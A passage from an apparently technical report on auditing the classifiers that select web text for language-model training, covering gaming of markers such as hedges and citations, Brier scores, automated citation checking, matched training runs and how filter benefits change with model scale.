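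Masking one marker can also make another more valuable. Suppose the regression model used earlier to explain classifier drift has two markers, hedges and citations. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with substance, and they are related to each other only through substance. The classifier's reading of substance again has an error variance of 1.

| | Both markers visible | Hedges masked |
|---|---|---|
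| Weight on the reading of substance | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Weight on hedges | 0.25 | None |
| Weight on citations | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Masking hedges improves the classifier by shifting weight towards substance, but it also makes each citation add more to the score. Publishers who adapt would have a reason to switch from hedges to citations, and the filtered text used for training would contain more citations even if no publisher adapted. If the developer masked citations too, the classifier would give more weight to whichever remaining feature correlated best with the labels, perhaps statistics or an academic tone.

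### Giving less weight to features that are easy to fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can manipulate. If their model is applied to citations, a page's citation count is its natural count, the number it would have without a filter, plus any citations added to raise its score. The number of extra citations is proportional to the filter's weight on citations, β, and to the publisher's ability or willingness to game the filter. The filter is meant to estimate the natural count.

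If natural counts and gaming ability both have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and are unrelated, the filter's average squared error is:

> error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The (1 − β)² term is the loss from ignoring useful information, and the β⁴ term is the loss from the gaming that the weight encourages.

| Policy | Weight on citations | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore citations | 0 | 1.00 |
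| Use the weight that was right before anyone gamed the filter | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep re-estimating the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, a developer who ignores gaming does no better than one who ignores citations. The best policy gives citations less weight than the current data seem to justify. This policy is hard to stick to, because new data collected under a weight of 0.59 would seem to justify raising it to 0.74.

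Frankel and Kartik have in mind cases such as a dominant search engine, where publishers respond to the engine's rules. Publishers mostly don't respond to training filters, so a single corpus developer would gain little by committing to a lower weight. Regular re-estimation produces most of the improvement in the table and doesn't depend on influencing publishers, but it requires fresh labels that measure substance, which a biased annotator model can't supply.

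### Random selection, secrecy and better criteria

Random selection reduces the reward for gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100 and are qualified if they score at least 50. Raising a score by one point uses up a third of the benefit of being accepted. A fixed cut-off of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but people who start at 50 or 51 have to raise their scores to be accepted, which doesn't make them any better qualified. If the rule instead accepted people at 49 a third of the time, people at 50 two thirds of the time and everyone at 51 or above, nobody would gain by raising their score, but the rule would make some mistakes at 49 and 50.

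A corpus filter could similarly raise the chance of keeping a page steadily from 0% at a score of 2 to 100% at a score of 4. At the mean scores from the audit, it would keep a typical sound but blunt page 30% of the time and a typical damaged page with markers 55% of the time. More blunt text would survive than with a strict cut-off of 3, and adding markers would matter less, but the filter would still be more likely to keep the damaged page.

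Random rules are also unstable. Braverman and Garg prove that once people stop gaming a random rule, the decision-maker can improve accuracy by abandoning it. When there are several decision-makers, each has little reason to accept extra errors for the benefit of the group.

Keeping the criteria secret takes almost no effort at first, but Braverman and Garg reject it as impractical because information is bound to leak over time. A developer who releases a filtered corpus reveals much about the criteria immediately, since anyone can compare the pages the filter kept with those it discarded. Secrecy also prevents independent audits, and it doesn't help with text that contains the markers even though its writer had no motive to game the filter.

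It would be better to choose criteria that are easier to meet honestly than to fake. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies a decision-maker who chooses which of several criteria to accept and knows the easiest way for each person to meet each one. If no unqualified person may be accepted, an efficient algorithm can find the set of criteria that maximizes the number of qualified people accepted. Allowing a limited number of mistakes makes the problem computationally hard. For web pages, even the easier version requires information that developers lack, such as how hard it would be for each publisher to invent a convincing measurement.

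### Fresh attacks and a test set kept from developers

An altered-document test can prove that a classifier is flawed but not that it is sound, because editors can't try every possible change. Gardner and colleagues make this point about contrast sets. For example, a classifier that ignores the word "probably" and irrelevant references may still reward invented statistics. Auditors therefore need new edits that target whatever the latest version of the classifier might have learned to use.

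They also need a fixed test set that doesn't target any particular classifier. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, since that fills the test with mistakes peculiar to that model. A fixed set makes it possible to compare versions of a classifier fairly, but fresh attacks are needed to look for markers the set doesn't cover.

Altered documents are not much use as a test once the classifier's developers have trained on them. The experiment with insertions and negations shows that a classifier can learn to handle one kind of edit even in documents it has never processed, so withholding the documents isn't enough. The auditor should also withhold some kinds of edit, and replace any kinds that the developers have seen.

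The auditor's findings need the same protection against chance. If an auditor tests 100 stock phrases that have no real effect, about five will still appear significant at the usual 5% level. To guard against this, Wang and Song explored their data with 300 of the public figures, then settled on their predictions and tested them once on the other 695. In the exploratory group, a famous name raised GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of job applicants' leadership by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. In the other group, the increase was 0.15 and was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

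## Checking selected text against outcomes

An altered-document test depends on people to judge whether a page's reasoning is sound, and they can make the same mistakes as the classifier. An outcome check uses evidence that the page's wording can't supply. In a truth check, an auditor checks whether claims in high-scoring text prove true more often than those in low-scoring text. In a training test, the auditor trains models on differently selected text and compares their accuracy and calibration.

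A filter that passes the truth check could still fail the training test. True pages may add nothing the model wouldn't have learned from the rest of the corpus, and false pages may be too rare to harm it much.

### Counting true claims

To check for truth, the auditor draws claims at random from pages above and below the threshold and hides the scores from whoever checks the claims. The pages on each side should cover the same subjects. Otherwise, a filter that only selects chemistry over politics could appear to select for truth.

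Suppose the auditor checks 400 claims from each side and finds that 92% of the high-scoring ones and 90% of the low-scoring ones are true. The margin of error on that two-point difference is about four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to two points would take 1,600 claims from each side.

Counting true claims also favours vague text, such as the invented remark that altitude "may affect how pasta cooks". A filter could raise the share of true claims just by selecting pages with vague claims. To detect this, the auditor has to consider how confidently each claim is worded.

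### The Brier score

Forecasters usually do this with the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

> Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the probability the writer gives to a claim, and *o* is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

In the next table, each writer makes ten claims, nine of which are true, and states the same probability every time.

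| Stated probability | Squared gap for a true claim | Squared gap for a false claim | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0925 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The writer who says 60% is never badly wrong about a single claim, but has almost twice the score of the one who says 95%. Even complete certainty does better than 60% here. For writers like these, whose claims are true a share *t* of the time, the formula simplifies to:

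> Brier score = *t*(1 − *t*) + (*f* − *t*)²

When nine claims out of ten are true, *t*(1 − *t*) is 0.09 for every writer, and the rest of the score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If only six of the ten were true, the writer who says 60% would score 0.24 and the one who says 95% would score 0.36, which is worse. So hedging improves the score only when the claims are doubtful, and otherwise worsens it.

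The score is hard to apply to web pages because few writers state a probability. The forum post *vague verbiage in forecasting* retells a case from 1961, when an adviser gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success. The adviser reportedly meant 25%, but President Kennedy thought the phrase meant better odds. The invasion failed, so the forecast scores 0.06 if "fair chance" means 25% and 0.36 if it means 60%.

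An auditor can group claims by hedging phrase and count how often each group proves true, without having to assign a probability to each phrase. If the claims with "probably" are true 85% of the time and those with "possibly" 84%, readers of that text can learn almost nothing about how likely a claim is to be true from which of the two hedges it uses.

Writers can also improve their scores by sticking to easy claims. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) dealt with this by comparing each forecaster's score with the average and spread of scores on the same question. That works on a forecasting site, where many people answer the same question, but few web pages make claims about exactly the same thing.

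Ten claims are also far too few to judge a writer. Someone whose claims are true 70% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and participants in the original Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, needed nine months to build such a record. An auditor testing a filter can get enough claims by pooling them from thousands of writers, but must still wait for the outcomes.

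### Whether hedged claims hold up better

Zong and colleagues compared the written justifications of the 500 best-scoring and 500 worst-scoring forecasters in their sample from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The best forecasters expressed uncertainty in a larger share of their statements, quoted other texts more often, and wrote more, averaging 69 tokens per justification against 47. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of the best group, while phrases such as "will continue to" were typical of the worst. A model given only the text classified forecasters into the correct group about 70% of the time.

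On that site, then, hedges and quotations were real signs of skill. But nobody was selecting forecasters for them at the time.

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, found something close to the opposite. They collected 299 attempts to replicate studies in psychology and behavioural economics, of which 42% had succeeded. After allowing for topic, sample size, reported statistics and much else, they found that the studies that replicated used more certainty words and gave more detail. The studies that failed were more abstract and more positive in tone. There was weaker evidence that they also used more words from a list that includes "may" and "might". Herzenstein and colleagues suspect that researchers' wording reflects their hunches about how solid a result is.

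Some of this evidence is crude. The most common "certainty" words in these papers include "all", "positive" and "total", which often have nothing to do with how sure the writer is. The researchers also tested so many word lists that a few would probably differ by chance.

Even so, wording predicted replication about as well as facts about the study. Given one study that replicated and one that didn't, a model using measures of style would rank the one that replicated higher about 68% of the time, and a model using facts such as sample size would do so about 70% of the time. When the style model had only the abstract, its rate fell to 57%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that a classifier that can process only the first 400 words of a page may also predict poorly.

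The forecasting and replication results don't necessarily conflict. The forecasters were all predicting uncertain events, so those who hedged may have been the ones who recognized the difficulty. The published studies deserved different levels of confidence, and vague wording could accurately reflect a weak result. A filter that always rewarded hedges would probably have selected better forecasters but weaker psychology studies.

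Anyone repeating these comparisons on web text should use a better measure of confidence than a count of hedges. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between the number of hedges in a scientific finding and readers' ratings of its certainty. One of its examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", is plainly uncertain but contains none of the listed hedges.

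The comparison should also stay within one field and one language. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews studies that found more hedging in German articles on applied linguistics than in Chinese ones, and more adverbs of uncertainty in Slovenian theses in the humanities and social sciences than in those in the natural sciences. If claims in the natural sciences were also easier to confirm, blunt claims would look more reliable in a mixed sample because more of them came from the natural sciences.

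### Checking citations automatically

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much quicker than waiting for a forecast to resolve or for someone to repeat an experiment, and software can now do part of the checking.

Confirming that a source exists is the easiest check, provided the software looks it up. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves the closest publication record and has a language model score how well the reference matches it, from 0 to 10. Just asking a model whether a reference is valid works badly, even with online search enabled. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models this way on 100 references, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best one reached 56% by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

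Record lookups can be wrong too. In a validation test for *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), all 75 references that the software had confirmed turned out to be real, but so did 8 of the 75 it had classed as hallucinated.

A real, on-topic source can still contradict the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, citing a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. In the study, six language models judged 624 pairs of claims and citations. They disagreed more often about relevance than about factual support, typically because a source was on the right subject but didn't support the claim.

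In *GANDR* (2026), a tool flagged legal claims that their sources didn't fully support. When the researchers compared its verdicts with those of two annotators with legal training, 80% of its flags were justified, and it caught 87.5% of the claims the annotators questioned.

But these rates imply that the annotators also questioned 11 of the 35 claims the tool had passed. The researchers took equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four labels, only one of which counts as a pass, so the tool had flagged nearly three quarters of the sample. If it flagged 20% of the claims in ordinary text, and its flags and passes were wrong as often as in this sample, it would catch only about 39% of the questionable claims.

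Other checkers also accept too many claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a language model 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers hadn't. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and agreement rose to 75% without it.

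A stricter checker makes fewer mistakes but confirms less. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports on attempts to trace the numbers in papers written by AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, accepted 102 claims as traceable and was right about 91 of them, which was 97% of all the traceable claims. When a strict rule-based checker also had to agree, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were traceable, but these were only 54% of all the traceable claims. A filter that kept only the claims both accepted would therefore discard almost half of the traceable ones. The researchers recommend sending uncertain cases to people, and warn that failing to verify a claim doesn't show that it is false.

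Unsupported claims are common enough to be worth looking for. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that sources did not support about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. People also misstate their sources. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports checking 15 carefully written claims in a first draft and finding that one contradicted its source and four overstated theirs.

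Citation checking can't test claims that have no citation, so it leaves out most blunt correct text, including the electrician's answer about the fuse. It also can't detect when a page faithfully describes a study that is wrong. Replication could catch some of those cases, but few studies are replicated. Of the 89 highly cited clinical studies in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, only 24 had a replication that met the researchers' criteria. Replications are presumably far rarer for research that a builder might cite about concrete.

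### Matched training runs

To learn what a filter does to a model, a developer has to train models that differ only in how the developer selected their text. The steps are simple, if expensive:

1. Take one pool of documents and select two training sets of the same size, one with the filter and one at random.
2. Train identical models on them, repeating each run with several random seeds.
3. Give the models questions with known answers and record both their answers and how confident they are.

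The random selection is an essential control because a developer who compares only two filters learns which is better, but not whether either is better than no filter.

A further control is to train a model on pages picked at random, with the same mix of subjects and formats as the filtered set. If this model does as well as the one trained on filtered text, the filter's only contribution was to change the mix. Results from Wettig and colleagues suggest this can happen.

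Evaluations should report accuracy and calibration separately. Suppose a model trained on filtered text gets 70% of the questions right but always gives 60% confidence, while one trained on random text gets 68% right and always gives 68% confidence. By the simplified formula, their Brier scores are 0.220 and 0.218. The model trained on filtered text is more accurate but scores slightly worse because it is underconfident. A developer can probably correct underconfidence in later training, but can't restore missing knowledge as easily.

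The available runs measure exam accuracy or the ability to predict text, not calibration.

### AutoData's comparison with random selection

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) included the random control that such tests need. Its pool was ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already filtered and balanced. Each method chose the same number of documents, about 2.6% of the pool.

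One method was a version of the DCLM classifier adapted to this pool. The researchers also had language models write 1,200 selection programs, or recipes. They trained a small model on each recipe's output and gave the scores to the language models so they could improve the next attempt. The table shows average scores on CORE, a set of 22 tests of common sense, reading and world knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Random selection | DCLM-style classifier | Recipe developed using CORE |
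|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.1041 | 0.1043 | 0.1142 |
| 286 million | 0.1403 | 0.1362 | 0.1430 |
| 537 million | 0.2053 | 0.2006 | 0.2009 |
| 897 million | 0.2364 | 0.2245 | 0.2389 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.2609 | 0.2470 | 0.2727 |

The classifier matched random selection with the smallest model and did worse with every larger one. At 1.3 billion parameters, the gap was more than twice the standard deviation across random-selection runs, although there were only three runs of each.

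The same classifier might still beat random selection on raw web text. Here, Nvidia had already removed most of the junk, so the classifier had little left to remove, and choosing the pages most like its examples may have made the corpus less varied. CORE doesn't measure honesty or calibration.

The best recipes kept a lot of randomness. The one developed using CORE picked half of its documents at random, and the one developed to predict held-out text picked a third at random. Both chose the rest using scores that combined simple features, such as length and variety of wording, with random noise. None of the recipes' gains over random selection on CORE was statistically significant, so the result is better evidence against strict ranking than for these particular recipes.

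Meng and colleagues also tried features closer to epistemic virtue. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read about 4.5 million of the documents and counted the false factual claims, reasoning steps and invalid steps in each. The table shows the best result the search found when it could use only some of the features. "Bits per byte" measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

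| Features available to the search | Bits per byte | Gain over random selection, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.95181 | – |
| Length and variety of wording | 0.95043 | 1.8 |
| Topic and format | 0.95041 | 1.8 |
| Predictability of the text | 0.95037 | 1.9 |
| Factual errors, reasoning steps and reasoning errors | 0.95021 | 2.1 |
| All of them | 0.95048 | 1.7 |

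Meng and colleagues have only slight evidence for their conclusion that the annotations provide useful information beyond what easily computed features capture. The annotations beat the single predictability feature by 0.00016, about a fifth of the standard deviation between random runs, and adding them to the easily computed features didn't help. Picking the best of many attempts also produces an apparent gain by luck. If results varied by chance as much as the random runs did, the best of 50 recipes with no real benefit would still appear, on average, 2.2 standard deviations better.

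The researchers never tested the three counts separately, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether removing factual errors helps. Better prediction of held-out text would not show that a model had become more truthful either, because that text also contains errors.

Gemini's method of counting errors could also favour vague pages. Its instructions were to list only errors it was confident about and to ignore "vague generalizations without specific claims". By this count, 72% of the documents had no factual errors. A page with no specific claims would score better than a detailed history with one wrong date. Any filter that counts checkable errors has this bias unless it also counts the checkable claims on each page.

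### Small tests and large models

Results from small training runs may not hold for large ones. Mohri and colleagues found that the best choice of filter changed with scale, and their largest models did best with no filter at all. They measured how well models predicted text from three collections. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, is itself filtered, so at large enough scale, training on the unfiltered crawl gave better predictions even of text that had passed a filter.

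How soon unfiltered text overtook filtered text depended on the size of both the model and the pool. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text beat a set of standard filtering rules after roughly one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens. It took about three passes with two billion tokens and about ten with ten billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text also beat the rules with the smallest sample, but never with the largest. For a model with 15 million parameters, it still trailed four of the five filters after 100 billion tokens of training.

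Limited budgets usually restrict developers to testing filters with small models and short runs. Filters help most under those conditions, so these tests will tend to overestimate their benefit at larger scale. In the AutoData results, too, the classifier looked best with the smallest model.

A developer can reduce this risk by running the comparison at several sizes and tracking how the gap changes, but the trend is only a guide. For example, the figure of 10³⁰ operations for the full crawl comes from extending such a trend far beyond any of the experiments. However, Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that training runs will reach a tenth of that by 2030.

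The measurements by Mohri and colleagues don't settle the question of factual accuracy. A model can predict text well on average and still repeat an error from an obscure page, and they acknowledge that models trained on the full crawl probably learn some inaccuracies in rare cases. Their search for false statements also used GPT-5 mini to judge documents, most of which neither supported nor contradicted the right answer. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2 documents per question supported the right answer, 0.14 contradicted it, and about 28 did neither.

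### Learning from how people react

Truth checks and training runs treat the text as fixed. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) show in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* that when people change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule, those changes can reveal which features affect the outcome.

Their example is a university whose records show that applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the university gives weight to grades, applicants study harder and later do better. If it gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones, the applicants do no better, and the link between cars and success weakens in the next year's data. The university then reduces the weight on cars.

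The same could happen with references. Suppose that on existing pages the number of references always equals the number of measurements the writer made, and that only measurements make a page sounder. A filter that gives half a point for each reference and half a point for each measurement predicts soundness perfectly, so the developer could not find the mistake with any amount of old data. Writers then discover that references are easy to add, and they add two to every page. The filter's predictions rise by one point, but the pages are no sounder. When the developer fits the weights again, only weights of 1 for measurements and 0 for references match the new data.

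Bechavod and colleagues prove that repeated refitting recovers the true weight of every feature that enough people have changed. A feature that nobody changes can keep the wrong weight indefinitely. They solve this by occasionally putting a large weight on an untested feature, so that people have a reason to change it.

The proof uses a linear model in which each person changes one feature and the decision-maker then observes the true outcome. The changes also have to be genuine, because if writers invent measurements, soundness doesn't improve and measurement starts to look as worthless as adding references.

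A corpus developer can't meet these conditions easily, because publishers rarely react to training filters and the truth of most pages is unknown. But a developer could find pages that gained references for other reasons between two snapshots of Common Crawl and check whether their claims became more accurate than those on similar pages that gained none.

### When outcome measures become targets

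Once developers choose filters by their results on a test, Goodhart's law applies to the test as well. Meng and colleagues' search is a mild example. The recipe it developed using CORE gained 7.3 standard deviations during the search. In the final comparison at the same model size, the recipe beat random selection by 0.010, less than the standard deviation between the random runs. CORE scores are noisy at that size, so the recipe may still be slightly better, but picking the top scorer out of hundreds of candidates also favors those that scored well by chance.

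Training a classifier to predict outcomes, instead of measuring them each time, creates a different problem because the classifier can learn from writing style. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* examined a model that predicts from a paper's text whether its results will replicate. The model's developers had reported that its predictions correlated with sample sizes and p-values, which was a good sign. But the new analysis found that the predictions also had a correlation of −0.45 with the number of named people, places and organizations in a paper, which has no obvious bearing on whether a result is real. The model had apparently learned partly from style. A corpus classifier trained on true and false claims could rely on markers in the same way, even though no annotator model had scored its training data.

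As with altered documents, it helps to withhold some test questions from whoever builds the filter. Forecasts are especially suitable because nobody knows the answers when the developer builds the corpus, so neither a publisher nor a search program can tailor text to them. But forecasts take time to resolve. If a useful set takes nine months, as in the Good Judgment Project, a developer who filters a corpus in October won't have the results until the following July, and may have released the model by then.
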